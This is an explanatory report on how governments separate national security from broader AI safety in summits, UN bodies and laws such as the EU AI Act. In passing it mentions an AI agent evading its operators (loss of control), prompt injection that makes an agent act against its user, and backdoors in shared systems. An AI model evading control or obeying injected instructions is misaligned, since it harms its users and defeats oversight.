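# Separating national security from broader safety in international AI cooperation

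## What do "safety" and "national security" mean in AI diplomacy?

Governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at large summits and United Nations conferences, where they sign public declarations about safety. Smaller groups of allied or otherwise friendly states also meet, mostly in private, to discuss what they regard as matters of national security. Some of the same risks come up in both settings, though different states take part.

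The first international AI summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had a public and a closed part. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union (EU) endorsed a public statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, ten countries and the EU, without China, met the heads of AI companies. They agreed to collaborate on testing new models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes the summit's final session as closed. Cuéllar's organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, was one of the few civil society groups with a seat.

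The chair's statement treats national security, safety and society as separate headings but defines none of them. Diplomats use these words loosely, and some of the disagreement about who should discuss what results from how they use them.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images or programming, whereas a narrow system might only read X-rays. The Bletchley signatories used a similar definition, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, but also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 may be unremarkable three years later.

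Broader safety means preventing any kind of harm from AI, including accidents, loss of control, and harm to individuals and society. In diplomacy, "safety" often has a narrower meaning. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged fairness, privacy and bias as important issues, but they reserved the phrase "particular safety risks" for frontier AI, meaning chiefly deliberate misuse and problems of control. The narrower usage has since become more common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered, and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of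 a new UN scientific panel.

A national security risk is a danger to the state or its population that security agencies handle. The usual examples are cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and technology theft by a rival. This definition depends partly on who handles a problem, so countries can classify the same risk differently. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged this when they wrote that states might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

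A government can also move a subject between safety and national security by assigning it to a different agency. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which AI developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to new frontier models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order puts an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, in charge alongside the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, and gives the national standards institute a consultative role.

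Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages) evaded its operators for a week before they shut it down, that would count under the first definition but probably not under the second. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe scenarios: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some consider them implausible, while others think they could lead to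 human extinction.

### Sorting five risks

The five examples below help show how far the two categories overlap. They are sorted using the definitions above; no government has published an agreed list.

| Example | Broader safety | National security |
|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring system | Yes | No |
| Theft of a model's weights | Indirectly | Yes |
| A biological weapon made with AI help | Yes | Yes |
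| An automated cyberattack | Yes | Yes, depending on attacker and target |
| An uncontrolled agent | Yes | Yes, if it threatens the state or many people |

A hiring system that marks down qualified applicants because of their sex or ethnicity harms individuals. Remedying this is a job for courts, employers and regulators, with no obvious role for security agencies. People disagree about how much attention such harms deserve within safety. Michael Frank suggests in a CSIS commentary, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, that this was in some ways the most contentious issue at Bletchley. Many civil society groups feared that a focus on frontier models would draw attention away from existing discrimination. In a speech during the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for an elderly person.

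Theft of model weights is at the national security end of the range. Weights are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. They add that companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, which is one practical reason for security agencies to be involved. Theft also affects safety, since a thief could remove the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. But the act itself is espionage or crime, and states are unlikely to discuss their defences candidly with a country they suspect of planning it.

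The guest list at Bletchley seems to have limited what participants talked about. Frank reports that discussion of cybersecurity there stuck to threats from non-state actors, while many specialists in Washington worried most about China, including industrial espionage against AI companies. He thinks an argument between rivals would have been out of place after the hosts had worked to get China to attend.

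Biological weapons are a concern for both broad safety and national security. An engineered disease could cross any border, so every state has a reason to want the risk reduced, and delegates at Bletchley discussed it on the broad first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) place biosecurity and cybersecurity together under risks to "global safety". Yet preventing such weapons is also long-standing work for security agencies, and the details of a test can be dangerous, because testers have to ask a model for help making a weapon and record how good its answers are. Bengio and colleagues note that some evaluators withhold their results entirely because of this sensitivity. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop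 biological weapons. The public therefore knows that the risk exists but cannot see much of the evidence about its size.

How an automated cyberattack is classified depends on who is attacking and what they attack. A gang that uses AI to extort money from a small firm is mainly a matter for the police. A foreign state that uses the same model to prepare an attack on a power grid is a matter for intelligence and defence agencies. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that both criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The victim may not know at first whether a criminal or a state-associated group is responsible.

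An uncontrolled agent is at first a safety failure, because no enemy is behind it. The Bletchley signatories accordingly listed "unintended issues of control" among the safety risks. The agent also becomes a national security risk if it breaks into government networks or disables essential services. Network defenders might reasonably take the intrusion for a hostile attack until they knew more.

The overlap matters because it includes subjects central to frontier AI diplomacy. The Bletchley signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which security agencies also routinely handle. A state that wanted to discuss only "safety" in public and only "national security" in private would have to decide where to discuss those two subjects.

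### Three different uses of "security"

The word "security" causes a further confusion, because people apply it to three subjects that call for different experts and different agreements.

Security risks from civilian AI models arise when someone uses a model developed for ordinary commercial purposes against a state or its population, for instance by asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. These risks are the main subject here. Military use of AI is a separate category, in which armed forces adopt the technology for their own purposes, such as selecting targets or operating autonomous weapons. The security of AI systems means protecting models, data and computers from attackers. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a website or database so that an AI agent reads them and acts against its user's wishes.

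The AI summits have kept military use off the agenda. A note at the head of the 2025 Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of earlier summits too. The United Nations has separated civil and military AI less strictly. When Secretary-General António Guterres opened a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, he appealed for global rules and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, as Tanner and colleagues report.

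International talks on AI can leave out military use and still address national security. The United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Paris participants could have addressed weapons advice from commercial chatbots, or criminal use of AI in hacking, without discussing military use.

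The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi shows how the meanings can blur. Its endorsers recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting the systems themselves (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The same sentence mentions "potential security aspects" without specifying them. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed this wording, which commits none of them to discussing weapons or espionage.

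Some cases belong under more than one heading. Preventing the theft of model weights is part of securing AI systems, and if the thief is a rival state, the theft is also a national security risk.

### The forums

The United Nations is the widest forum. In July 2026, it held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. A 40-member scientific panel, separate from the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, gave the meeting a first assessment of the evidence.

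The AI summit series brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society at irregular intervals. It has no permanent organisation comparable to the UN, and the host has considerable influence over the theme.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 (AI Safety Summit). About 150 representatives attended, by the UK government's count.
- Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit). South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it jointly.
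- Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025 (AI Action Summit). Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement; the United States and the United Kingdom did not.
- New Delhi, India, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit). Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration.
- Geneva, Switzerland, planned for 21–22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The two priorities in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) are prosperity for all and trustworthy, responsible and safe use.
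- United Arab Emirates, planned for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies whose leaders meet every year with the EU. Its main contribution to AI governance so far is the Hiroshima AI Process, which in October 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

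The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members routinely share secret information, which none of the larger forums can do.

Testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Ten such bodies belong to an International Network, founded in 2024 to compare methods.

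Diplomats often describe the members of a small group as "like-minded". The term has no legal definition and no fixed membership. It means that states have chosen each other as partners because of shared interests, alliances or values, and the partners vary with the purpose. The UK government's 2023 statement on testing uses a close equivalent, referring to governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". The states at the session it covered matched no existing alliance. South Korea and Singapore took part, although neither belongs to the G7 or the Five Eyes, while New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, did not. The United States has formed another group through Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for computer chips and minerals, whose 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 included Germany, Panama and Kazakhstan. Outsiders therefore learn little from the term about who a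 government's partners are or what a state would have to do to become one.

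## Why do governments keep national security apart from wider safety?

Officials and researchers have given six main reasons for discussing national security separately from broader AI safety. Two are reasons for secrecy, because attackers can learn from test results and because security agencies hold the relevant expertise and intelligence. Two more are reasons to keep membership small, because a participating state may itself be the threat and because small groups agree faster. The fifth is competitive advantage, since governments want the same AI capabilities for their own defence and intelligence work. The sixth is that states guard their sovereignty over security decisions, which is a reason to keep commitments loose in a forum of any size.

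### Reasons for secrecy

When testers get dangerous help out of a model, they record which prompts worked and which safeguards failed, and that record could help the wrong person. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a method for scoring dangerous capabilities could guide someone trying to build a model that has them. The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) said it kept its methods confidential because people who knew the details could manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on sensitive and security-related information.

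This reason applies much more to the details of a test than to its conclusion. In 2026 the AI Security Institute publicly reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. That statement tells attackers little, but it alerts network defenders in other countries that they should prepare. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives trust and public understanding as reasons for publishing test evidence, and says that findings also go to national security partners.

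Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, made the best-known case for the special role of governments shortly before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models quickly. He therefore did not want them "marking their own homework", and he added that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He repeated this point when he closed the summit, according to Data Center Dynamics. The reason, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is that security evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge".

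For example, someone judging whether a chatbot's advice on attacking a power grid would work needs to know how the grid's operators defend it. Judging how much the advice matters also requires knowing who is planning such attacks, and intelligence agencies protect the sources that tell them. The UK's AI Security Institute has therefore kept close links with these agencies. According to its *Fourth progress report*, its advisory board in 2024 included a deputy national security adviser and Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

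Still, "only governments" is too strong. The UK government wrote in the same 2023 paper that tests for misuse would draw on expertise inside and outside government, and that most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the leading companies. It complained that outsiders could not verify those companies' results, but people outside a government cannot verify its secret tests either.

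Sunak's argument also compares governments with companies, so it supports involving security agencies but not excluding other governments, which have security agencies of their own. In the same speech, Sunak promised to make the institute's work "available to the world" and defended his invitation to China. A government could satisfy both reasons for secrecy by publishing its conclusions and restricting the details to people with security clearance from any country it trusted.

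### Reasons for a small membership

Governments find it hard to trust a state they regard as a likely attacker, since any description of their own weak points would help that state. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that before the Bletchley summit, the British government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", barred Huawei from the UK's 5G networks, and joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange.

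Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to reconsider the invitation. In a letter quoted in City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and would not abide by anything the summit agreed. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said China could attend, but that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions for "like-minded countries". Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports his remark and adds that China did take part in the second day's leaders' meeting, though Britain did not publicly acknowledge it. China did not back the agreement on testing.

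Governments that fear espionage need a different remedy from those that fear broken promises. They can protect secrets by excluding a state from talks, but they can still make an agreement with a state that might cheat if they can check its conduct.

The main objection to excluding a state is that it does nothing about the risks that state creates. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government and written by Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, argued that excluding China would not slow its development of AI, and that rules could not properly be called global without China's signature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese AI specialists grew more concerned about catastrophic risks after the summit, and wrote that China, like Britain, now sees these risks as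 a national security imperative.

Some safety work may also be harmless to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, notes that some safety advances offer little competitive advantage and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. The comparison is limited because neither company expects the other to attack it.

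The argument from speed applies even without an enemy. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why small groups cooperate more easily. In a large group, each member receives only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution, and the others may not notice if it contributes nothing. Shirking is easier to see in a small group, and one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort. Larger groups also find it harder to negotiate, since every additional government brings its own interests and, where a text needs consensus, another veto.

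Miles Kahler argued in *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992) that even large groups of states can cooperate if they have suitable institutions, for instance when a core of major powers does much of the bargaining inside a wider body.

AI diplomacy now takes place in both small and large groups of states. Tanner and colleagues report that the G7's talks in the summer of 2026 covered supply chain security, sharing information about incidents, and AI infrastructure, and that France, as host, brought in five partner countries, including India and Kenya. The UN dialogue that followed was open to 193 states. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends two tracks of participation for the summits and a more durable secretariat. It argues that informal governance and agendas set by each host have limited the summits' long-term effect on policy.

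Bletchley was one small test of whether fewer participants achieve more, and the result was discouraging. Martin found both the 28-country declaration and the smaller group's agreement with companies "relatively thin on detail". He also warned that the governments of most of the world's population would not happily follow what might look like "an Anglo-American discussion". Ten states that reached a quick agreement would still have to persuade everyone else. If speed is their only motive, they can publish their drafts and let other states join later.

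### Competitive advantage

A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to criminals, network defenders and intelligence agencies. A government that tests such a model also learns what its own agencies could do with it. The UK institute has partnered with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took this as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. A government with such plans has a reason to withhold some findings even from friendly countries, because sharing them would reduce its lead.

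Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI in 2023, tried to separate safety from this competition. He told City A.M., in *UK minister*, that the Bletchley summit would discuss safety and not technological advances, "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies". But some technological advances also improve safety. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance.

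Keeping an advantage secret can also conceal a weakness. The AI Now Institute warns that using frontier models in defence may endanger national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that competition serves the leading states at all, arguing that cooperation can reduce both the dangers of advanced AI and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive strategic advantage. This argument depends on governments accepting that a race is dangerous, and a government that thinks catastrophe unlikely, or expects to win, will probably reach a different conclusion.

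*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, ordinary choices about domestic regulation become questions of "national survival". Companies have adopted the same language. Amazon told the US government that the country's economic and national security interests were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets".

A government's wish to stay ahead in AI can justify controls on exports or on access to models, but it is a weak reason for refusing to tell other countries about a danger to their populations.

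### Sovereignty

Sunak also said in his October speech that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". Voters blame their own government after an attack, so governments are reluctant to let an international body decide what counts as a threat or how to respond. Binding commitments are a particular problem because checking compliance may mean inspecting security agencies. This reluctance helps explain the loose wording of the summit declarations and the national security exemptions in many laws and mandates. It is not enough on its own to justify secrecy or a small group, since 193 states can sign a text that leaves each of them free to make these decisions.

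Rivals have nevertheless accepted intrusive monitoring when they received the same rights in return. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carried only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed state could inspect the aircraft beforehand or provide one itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which required intensive monitoring with specially designed equipment. It proposes that a US-led partnership of allies develop frontier models and later become the place where rivals monitor each other's AI.

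These precedents show that sovereignty is negotiable, but also that states can withdraw their consent, as the United States did when it left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia did in 2021. AI would also be harder to monitor than missiles, because missiles are large and countable while a copy of a model's weights is a computer file.

### What could rivals safely work on together?

The danger of a rival's presence depends partly on what the rival would learn. Bucknall and colleagues, whose institutions are all in Europe or North America, examine this for technical research on AI safety. Their paper relies on structured judgement, not experiments. They first looked at why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies. They then used basic ideas from game theory to sort the risks of cooperation, and assessed how far each risk applied to four areas of research. They did not try to measure the benefits.

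In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In AI, contacts between scientists developed well before official ones. China overtook the UK in 2017 as the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers, but the American and Chinese governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI only in May 2024.

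The paper names four risks:

- Joint safety research could advance the most capable models everywhere, including their harmful capabilities.
- It could help a rival catch up, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources that partners share along the way.
- It could expose secrets from outside AI. A study of how well AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
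- It could give a partner the opportunity to do damage, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in a shared system.

The authors rated each research area against each risk. The table puts the areas with the lowest ratings first.

| Research area | Advances frontier capabilities | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
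| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all parties already know, so there is little to leak. However, states sometimes shape international standards to their own advantage.

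Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The parties can limit a check to agreed facts, but an inspector in a data centre might also notice its security systems, and a partner who helped design the method could build in a way to fake compliance. One proposal is to develop such tools openly and pay people who find flaws.

Evaluations are riskier because the techniques for testing a model's limits can also improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. Tests for cyber, chemical or biological capabilities also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Sharing infrastructure, meaning computers and software, is risky because a partner could tamper with a computing cluster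 meant for safety research or use it to build something harmful.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they say rivals should not necessarily avoid the harder two. Within evaluations, they suggest concentrating on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

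The ratings aren't quantified or weighted, though one serious leak could matter more than several small ones. They also predate the jump in cyber capabilities that the UK institute found in 2026, which has probably made cyber evaluations more sensitive. Even so, the paper helps governments ask what a particular piece of joint work would reveal, which is a more precise question than whether to invite China. They can exclude a rival from cyber testing while agreeing with it on how to report incidents.

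### Security as a claim to special powers

A government can also benefit from calling an issue a matter of security. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a founding text from 1995, treats the word "security" as a speech act, like making a promise. When a representative of the state applies the word to a development, the state claims "a special right" to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver concludes that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and that those in power can use the label to gain control of an issue.

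Wæver wrote partly against colleagues who wanted to extend the concept of security to the environment, welfare and migration. He thought the word carries an image of threat and defence and gives the state an important role, which is "not always an improvement". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses the further danger that emergency responses may escape legal and political control.

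Declaring something a security threat is not enough, because an audience has to accept the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies this condition to AI. People can check warnings about familiar AI tools against their own experience, but not claims about much more advanced systems. Security agencies can also classify information and restrict who attends a session, so the people who are supposed to accept the claim may be unable to see the evidence for it.

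The theory does not show whether a threat is real. Instructions that would help someone make a pathogen are dangerous whether or not a minister calls them a security threat. The theory is more useful for questioning broad claims, such as the idea that a country's survival depends on its companies' lead in AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, has made a political version of this criticism. PBS News' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* quotes him as opposing "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI.

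Chinese policy nevertheless joins the two subjects closely, starting with the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near each other in official AI documents from China, the EU and the United States between 2023 and 2025. *Anquan* had more connections than any other term in the Chinese texts, and the word most closely associated with it was "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness", and in the European ones to "health".

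Word patterns in policy documents are only indirect evidence of what negotiators think, and one of the American texts was an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the finding suggests that an invitation to discuss safety without security needs more explanation in Beijing than in London, even though Chinese has a specific term for national security, *guojia anquan*.

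## Which laws and mandates leave national security out?

Governments have also written the separation between national security and other uses of AI into law, usually through a national security exemption, a clause that puts national security activities outside a law, treaty or mandate. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain one. The UN General Assembly instead barred its new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue from dealing with military AI, but their mandate does not rule out national security.

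To compare the texts, suppose an American company sells a general-purpose language model to businesses across Europe. An EU country's intelligence agency also buys access and uses the model to search intercepted messages for signs of foreign espionage.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere, and to organisations in the EU that use such systems. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, limits this scope in two main ways. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems in so far as companies or agencies supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to any type of body, so it covers a private contractor working for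 an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

The exclusion reflects Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which says national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In recital 24, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, lawmakers also cite the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already apply to it. For military uses, they add that public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force.

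In the example, the company must follow the Act because it sells the model to civilian customers. The Act does not cover the agency's search for spies, even if the agency has modified the model. If the agency lends its tool to the police for a fraud investigation, the Act covers that use, and the police should make sure the tool complies. If the company built a separate system solely for the agency's national security work, the Act would not apply to that system at all.

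Some of the duties that do apply have not yet taken effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the national security exclusion unchanged.

The exclusion depends on why someone uses a system, not on the kind of danger it creates. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models includes harm to public health, safety and public security. A company whose commercial model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon therefore cannot avoid its duties by calling the risk a national security problem. The exclusion keeps the EU out of security agencies' work but lets it regulate many of the threats they worry about.

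### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe can also sign it. Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently.

A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect its national security interests. A government could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. Where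 the relevant treaties require it, the measures must also be necessary and proportionate.

The convention excludes national defence entirely, and the parties have no choice about this. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which has always kept defence out of the organisation's work. They added that other international law still covers military AI. Stoyanova similarly argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's scope must be understood in light of the organisation that negotiated it.

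The agency's country would not have to apply the convention to the search for spies, but the search would still have to comply with whichever human rights treaties the country has joined. For a member of the Council of Europe, these include the European Convention on Human Rights, which CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) calls the centrepiece of the Council's human rights system. A party outside Europe would not be bound by that treaty, but it might have similar obligations under the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

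The convention covers the company's ordinary business. Governments must address the risks that private companies create, but they can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take other suitable measures. The convention also covers ordinary police work, as long as the country's national security interests "are not at stake".

### The UN resolutions

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The preamble of the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to the "non-military domain".

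Negotiators introduced this limit in stages. In the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, an earlier agreement on which the resolution builds. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, of July 2025, extended the limit to what the Panel and the Dialogue may do. Under the third draft's wording, the two bodies might still have looked at military questions when they came up.

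However, member states did not exclude national security, and they listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among the Dialogue's subjects. The Panel's first report covered seven areas, including security. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where participants noted that the Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* had converged on many of the same issues, including biosecurity.

The UN handles military AI on a separate track. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning. It excludes civilian AI, so the civilian and military mandates are meant to fit together without overlapping. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* continues a third track for autonomous weapons. None of these resolutions is a binding treaty.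 Resolution 79/325 mainly settles what the new bodies may study and discuss, and it gives governments no rules for using AI.

The Panel may study the risks of the company's commercial model. Whether it may study the agency's use is less clear, because the General Assembly did not define "military". Britain's GCHQ is a civilian agency that answers to the foreign secretary, while the US National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department. If both used the same model to search intercepted messages for spies, a strict reading based on which institution runs the search would put only the American search in the military domain. A reading based on purpose might treat both as civilian until someone used the results to choose a military target.

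Countries that disagree about the UN's role in AI have likewise excluded military uses. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution also excludes military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

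### The wording compared

None of these texts names a body to settle borderline cases, so the column on who decides gives the most likely reading, not a formal rule.

| Text | What it excludes | Who decides | What duties remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states at first, though EU courts could overrule them | National and international law; the AI Act for any other use |
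| Convention, Article 3(2) | Activities protecting a party's national security interests, unless the party chooses to include them | Each party | Human rights law and respect for democratic institutions |
| Convention, Article 3(4) | National defence | The treaty itself; parties cannot opt in | Other international law |
| UN resolution 79/325 | Military AI, but not national security as such | Probably the Panel, and the co-chairs who choose the Dialogue's topics | Existing law; the resolution adds no rules for using AI |
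| UN resolution 79/239 | Civilian AI | States taking part in the military talks | Existing international law |

### Where dual use makes the boundary unclear

Most general-purpose AI models can be dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military or security purposes. European lawmakers dealt with this by having each use judged separately. That works if the intelligence agency looks only for spies and the police look only for fraud. But suppose the agency searches one set of messages for both spies and drug smugglers, and passes what it learns about the smugglers to the police. The search then no longer has an exclusively national security purpose. A court might apply the AI Act to the whole search, or only to the part about smuggling.

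The line between national security and public security causes similar problems. The AI Act excludes national security but covers police work against threats to public security, and terrorism can threaten both. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public to prevent a terrorist attack need permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. An intelligence service doing the same for national security would not need this permission under the Act. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of body, so the police might try to claim it too.

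Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says the two kinds of security are hard to tell apart and warns of legal uncertainty. It also finds that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020, the court held that EU privacy law applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to pass data to intelligence agencies, because a national security purpose does not by itself place a measure outside EU law. By excluding private bodies as well as public ones, lawmakers appear to have tried to go further than the court would allow. The article says a future ruling might bring the AI Act back into line with the case law.

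The exclusion in Article 2(3) clearly covers the agency's search tool, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that a company trained solely for the agency. The article refers to AI systems, and the Act defines general-purpose models separately, as components that developers can build into many different systems.

The same flaw can also affect both national security and civilian uses of a model. If the agency discovered that the model could be tricked into revealing confidential data, the company's civilian customers would probably face the same problem. The AI Act would not require the agency to report the flaw, and the agency might prefer to keep quiet if foreign governments used models with the same flaw. The legal boundary between the two uses could therefore make civilian users less safe.

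### Do the exemptions leave the most dangerous uses unregulated?

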